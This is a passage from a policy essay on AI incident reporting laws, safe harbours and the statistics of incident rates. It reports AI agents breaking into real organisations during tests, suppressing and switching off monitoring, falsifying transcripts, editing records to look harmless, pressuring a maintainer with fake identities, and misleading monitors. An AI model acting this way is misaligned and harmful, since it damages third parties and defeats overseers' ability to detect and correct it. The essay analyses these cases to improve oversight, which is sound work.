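Cal OES could avoid the problem by publishing only a total, but the public would learn very little from "five incidents". It would be more useful to publish an account of each serious incident, including the company's name, once the company has fixed the weakness. For near misses, officials could publish the lesson without naming the company or giving the details, much as Pennsylvania's safety agency did with the coloured wristbands. Legislators would need to amend SB 53 to let Cal OES name companies in its summary.

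### What could developers black out?

The FRONTIER Act would give federal officials more information than the public gets. A developer could redact its published reports on much the same grounds as under state law, but the Commerce Department would get a full copy. The developer could also delay publishing a report on a model that it had released only to customers bound to secrecy for security reasons, if it sent the report to the department first.

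The U.S. House of Representatives text adds another ground for redaction, the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". This could be a problem because people read safety reports largely to learn how the company prevents risks. A developer has good reason to hide the exact wording of a filter that blocks questions about weapons, since someone could use it to get around the filter, but it has less reason to hide whether the filter works.

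The independent verifiers' reports could be redacted only as far as "reasonably necessary". Federal officials, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could ask the department to review a redaction they thought too broad, and the department would have 30 days to decide. The bill sets up no similar review for the developer's own transparency reports, which the public is more likely to read.

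The bill is also confusing about the annual audits. Under one provision, the department would receive a redacted copy of the audit report and could ask to see a redacted version. Another requires developers to send an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress should clarify this before developers' lawyers interpret it themselves. It may have time, since AI bills have been moving slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those bills had reached the House floor.

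Verifiers' reports would be exempt from the federal freedom of information law. That exemption does not mention incident reports, so to withhold those the department would probably have to rely on the law's general protection for confidential business information, and journalists could challenge that in court.

### Should candid reporters get a safe harbour?

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some legal consequences if they meet certain conditions. GovAI recommends trying one for AI developers to encourage early and candid reports. Under the FRONTIER Act, injured people could sue verifiers only over wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, but the Act's reporting section gives developers no legal protection. State attorneys general who opted in would receive the incident reports, and the section does not limit what else they could use the reports for.

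In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warned that reporting could expose companies to lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that wants a national incident database, disagreed, arguing that a company that reported an incident, learned from others and made improvements would have documents showing that it had acted reasonably.

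Both could be right about different companies. If a company reports a danger and then fixes it, the report is good evidence for its defence, but if it does nothing, the report proves that it knew about the danger. This gives developers a reason to fix the dangers they find, though it also gives careless developers a reason not to look for them.

#### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of creating a public nuisance. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders making the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, plus penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000.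 Counting misled customers instead could produce a far larger figure, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than either penalty.

California's case against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own publications. Boone (2026) gives two examples in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers may decide to have lawyers review such papers before publication.

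But OpenAI published both after California opened its investigation in September, so the threat of a lawsuit did not silence it. It is harder to judge what OpenAI left out. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI recently admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports an allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The two figures may not count incidents in the same way, and no court has ruled on the claims. If the figures are roughly right, the public did not know of two thirds of the incidents until the state sued.

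The complaint also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, had engaged constructively with the state, and was being singled out over something every major AI lab has found.

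Some of the people with a claim to know what happened were victims. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked code databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. An organisation whose records an agent has read may need to warn its patients or customers, and it can't do so if the only account is in a confidential file.

A safe harbour would not have led OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack earlier, because OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. It might have led OpenAI to report the other incidents, at least those it already knew about. Most of them probably fell below SB 53's threshold, so OpenAI had no duty to report them and some reason not to.

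#### What would a safe harbour protect?

A rule modelled on the 2005 patient safety law would leave most of California's case intact.

| Material | Could the state use it against the developer? |
|---|---|
| Agents' logs and other records the developer keeps anyway | Yes |
| An incident report that the law requires | Yes |
| The developer's public statements about safety | Yes |
| A voluntary analysis of causes, prepared for a safety body | No, except in some criminal cases |

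The claim that OpenAI misled the public depends largely on its public statements, and the state could still demand the logs. But the state would lose the engineers' frank explanation of what went wrong. That could matter because logs from hundreds of agents are hard to interpret without help, just as an injured patient may struggle to work out from a chart why a nurse gave the wrong drug.

The developer should therefore get the protection only if it reports promptly, preserves the logs, tells anyone its models have harmed and answers officials' factual questions. It should get no protection for a failure it had already promised to fix, and it should still have to pay for any damage. Near misses are the best place to start, because nobody was harmed and so secrecy can't weaken a victim's legal case.

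There is no good evidence yet that developers would report more under such a rule, so a legislature should set an end date. The legislature could let the protection lapse after two or three years if officials had not received more near-miss reports, or more useful ones.

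## Where does the comparison between health data and AI reporting fail?

A health department collects reports from thousands of doctors, laboratories and hospitals, many of them short of staff. An AI regulator deals with a few companies, all of which employ software engineers and already record much of what their models do. In those respects AI reporting should be easier. But AI incidents are much harder to count, so a regulator may learn a lot from one incident without knowing how common such incidents are.

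### What should be easier?

The inspector general's doctors had to read hundreds of patients' records to find harm that hospitals hadn't reported. AI developers can search much faster. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The review covered 141,006 runs, each a complete attempt at a task by an AI agent.

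The quick search also missed some relevant transcripts because the AI agent Anthropic had relied on to find them overlooked some. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that staff had found the missing set in August and that it included a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. OpenAI's review is slower. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its "petabytes of agent activity logs" will take months to go through.

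A developer's logs also cover only its own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, which makes it harder for the developer to see incidents, as Matias and Zhang (2026) point out in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. And when an agent misbehaves inside a company, there may be no outside record, comparable to an insurer's claims data, to check the company's logs against.

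Frontier AI developers have in-house experts who can answer detailed questions that a small hospital couldn't, but officials may not know enough to challenge the answers. Even outside specialists struggle. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, and most were so long that the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents they considered "often-unreliable". OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the published report, though METR praised its openness.

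### What should be harder?

A positive stool culture for *Salmonella* means much the same thing in every state, but AI incidents have few settled categories, and the technology changes faster than people can agree on them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) gives the example of a list of AI techniques drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other" on that list. Updating it would fix that but make the new figures hard to compare with the old ones.

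It is also unclear whether a repeated failure is one incident or several. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave agents a hard hacking exercise with internet access. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent created fake identities to pressure a software project's maintainer to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 such actions but describes them as "not separate incidents", because most belonged to one sustained effort. A regulator could reasonably record 19 incidents, 10, or only a few.

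Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests a way to avoid fixed categories. Before releasing a model, the developer would write down its argument that the model is safe, and an incident would be any event that weakened a claim in that argument. For example, if a developer claims that its model can't help an amateur find and exploit software flaws, and an amateur then does so with the model's help, that is an incident even if it causes no damage. This definition wouldn't need rewriting for each new model. But developers that made different claims would report different things, and a developer that made few claims would have few incidents to report, so officials could investigate the reports but couldn't sensibly add them up.

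AI products also change within months. When Anthropic recreated one of its incidents as a test, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. By the time California publishes an annual summary, companies may have replaced many of the models it covers.

Unlike the bacteria in health data, AI agents can alter their own records. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked out how to make it look as if they had run a different command. They had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. When someone publicly questioned the malicious code in AISI's test, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

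A model can also mislead a monitor without tampering with anything. Anthropic saw no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but one type of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated.

Developers could make incident reports less reliable by training models on what the reports reveal. Lemieux and Abouzeid cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for writing down bad intentions, and the models hid their intentions but continued to misbehave. A developer that did the same could end up filing fewer incident reports while the incidents continued.

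### Why does a count need a denominator?

Connecticut's auditors expressed infections as a rate per 1,000 days of central line use, because ten infections are a bad result for a hospital with 1,000 patients but a good one for a hospital with 100,000. The incident report that SB 53 requires has no field for the number of runs, so California can't calculate a comparable rate.

An incident rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search, the figure was seven runs in about 481 million transcripts, or one in 69 million. The rate fell because Anthropic had added transcripts from other kinds of work, including many tests unrelated to hacking, not because the models had become safer. AISI's rate was one run in 12, but it had deliberately provided internet access, and some of its instructions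 wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution. A useful report would include in the denominator only the runs in which the incident could have happened, and would describe their conditions.

#### What do zero reports mean?

Suppose a developer makes 1,000 runs and reports no incidents. If each run has a probability *p* of an incident and the developer reports every one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

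(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who haven't yet had a particular complication. If none of *n* patients has had the complication, and *n* is more than 30, the upper limit on its probability is about 3/*n*.

If the developer reports only one incident in five, each run has a probability of *p*/5 of producing a report. The clean record limits *p*/5 to 0.3%, so *p* could be as high as 1.5%. If the developer reports a share *r* of its incidents, the limit on *p* is about 3/(*rn*).

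| Share of incidents reported | Upper 95% limit after 1,000 runs with no reports | Incidents in 1 million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| One in two | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| One in five | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| One in 20 | 6% | 60,000 |

According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the runs behind two incidents it reported. If a company with that coverage had no other way to find incidents, it would report only about a fifth of them, even if its monitors caught every incident in the samples they covered and the company reported every one they caught.

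A regulator could estimate part of *r* by testing a developer's monitor on known cases. In a separate study of models that cheat in tests, AISI checked its monitor against examples people had found by hand, and presented its counts as lower bounds. But such a test measures only the share of incidents the monitor detects, not the share of those the company reports. If a monitor detects 40% of incidents and the company reports half of those, *r* is again one in five.

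#### When does the calculation break down?

According to O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business*, the shortcut requires events that are independent, have only two possible outcomes and have a constant probability. The version with underreporting also requires a known *r* that is the same for every incident. AI agents can break nearly all of these conditions.

**Independence.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face shared methods and assigned each other work on their message board. In AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. Agents can also fail together without communicating, as when four runs of the same faulty Anthropic test attacked the same company. Suppose the 1,000 runs come in 20 batches of 50, and the runs in each batch either all go wrong or all go right. The regulator then has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit rises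 from 0.3% to about 14%, even with full reporting.

If the probability of failure varies between models, a clean record can still limit the average risk across the runs tested, but it is little help in predicting how next month's model will behave. In AISI's test, nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 went wrong, compared with one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol and none of 44 with the other five models combined. These results don't even show that the five models with clean records were safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. With only 44 runs between them, their true failure rate could be almost 7%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's observed rate was 3%.

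AI incidents may not be reported at a constant rate, because an agent that hides its actions makes its own incident less likely to reach the regulator. If hidden incidents are also the most dangerous, the regulator will miss the reports it most needs.

Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance advises companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from the rate of voluntary reports.

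Even honest and complete reports would not reliably show how likely the worst harms are. Ortega compares the potential harms of advanced AI with nuclear accidents and pandemics, which can kill thousands of people or more. To show with 95% confidence that such an event happens in fewer than one in a million runs, a developer would need three million independent runs without one. If it reported only one in five such events, it would need 15 million runs with no reported event. Nobody should wait for disasters to happen in order to measure their rate more precisely.

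### What happens when one company stops reporting?

If 5,000 hospitals each report an equal share of the infections in a state's data, the state loses 0.02% of the cases when one hospital stops reporting. A regulator that gets equal shares of its data from five AI developers loses 20% when one stops, the same proportion the state would lose if 1,000 hospitals stopped.

Statisticians can often estimate a hospital's missing figures from those of similar hospitals, but they can't reliably do this for an AI company, because the other companies use different models, tests and monitors. Suppose five companies each report ten incidents a year. If one stops reporting, the total falls from 50 to 40, and a careless reader of the annual summary would think AI had become safer.

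A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence when almost everyone has responded. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a city where nobody reports a burglary. This is much more reassuring if 99% of residents responded than if 10% did. But if four AI developers report no incidents and the fifth doesn't reply, all of the incidents could be at the fifth.

One advantage of having only five or so companies to oversee is that an AI regulator would notice at once if one missed a deadline, and could call it the same day.

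### How can one report be useful without statistics?

OpenAI's detailed disclosure in July led Anthropic to run a search that uncovered four incidents it hadn't known about, even though the disclosure didn't show how often agents escape from tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the break-ins either.

Investigators can also rerun an AI incident, which doctors cannot do with a patient's case. Anthropic restarted its models from points partway through the incidents, sometimes after changing the evidence they were given. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a company that it had identified as real. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. This suggests that stating clearly in the instructions which systems an agent may attack would help prevent such incidents.

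In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort that its newest model stopped once it identified its target as real. When researchers reran that incident, the model continued the attack in most cases, so the good outcome may have been luck. A regulator that stopped investigating after the first report would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Reruns are also limited because they are simulations, which a model may identify as tests.

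CSET recommends an independent board to investigate the root causes of AI accidents, as similar boards do in transport. Such a board needs the logs, access to the model and people who can explain both, but it doesn't need a count of accidents.

Investigators shouldn't treat the cases they see as typical. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of suspicious AI behaviour that users described on the social network X, warns that people mostly post about dramatic cases. It concludes that nobody can determine the true rate of such behaviour without developers' internal monitoring data.

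### Should reporting be mandatory or voluntary?

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine US industries and identified seven choices that define a reporting system. One is whether reporting is mandatory or voluntary. The other six can help a legislature make that choice, and their rough implications for frontier AI are as follows.

| Choice | Suits a mandatory duty | Suits a voluntary channel |
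|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Holding companies to account | Learning from mistakes |
| Who reports, and to whom | Developers, to a regulator | Employees, users and outsiders, to a body that can't punish them |
| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Definite events, such as theft of a model's weights | Strange behaviour that fits no category yet |
| How close it came to harm | Serious harm and clearly defined near misses | Other near misses and weaknesses |
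| Anonymity | The company gives its name | Officials protect the reporter's identity |
| What happens next | Audits, investigations and penalties | Shared lessons |

A mandatory duty works best when companies can't argue about what it covers. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on US data breach laws. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report these breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. When states closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

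Frontier AI probably needs both mandatory and voluntary reporting. A developer is unlikely to volunteer evidence that could lead to a fine, so a regulator needs to require reports of serious events. It also needs to require the number of runs, because it can't interpret the reports without that number. Voluntary reporting is needed because a legislature can't list every warning sign in advance, and the person who notices one may be an engineer whose manager thinks it is harmless. The two systems should be separate because, as Wei and Heim find, the threat of punishment discourages candour, so systems rarely succeed at both accountability and learning.

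Most health mandates depend on an organisation to report, which is a weakness compared with aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation workers can report directly to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. With some exceptions, the aviation regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

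Other industries have had trouble copying NASA's voluntary reporting scheme for aviation. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar NASA scheme, and some later left. NASA's scheme for veterans' hospitals attracted very few reports. AI companies compete fiercely and have almost no unions, whereas unions help to run some of aviation's other voluntary schemes. Anonymity would also be harder to protect in AI. Thousands of pilots might have described the same confusing runway, but perhaps six engineers know about a particular failure in an unreleased model, and their employer could easily guess which of them reported it.
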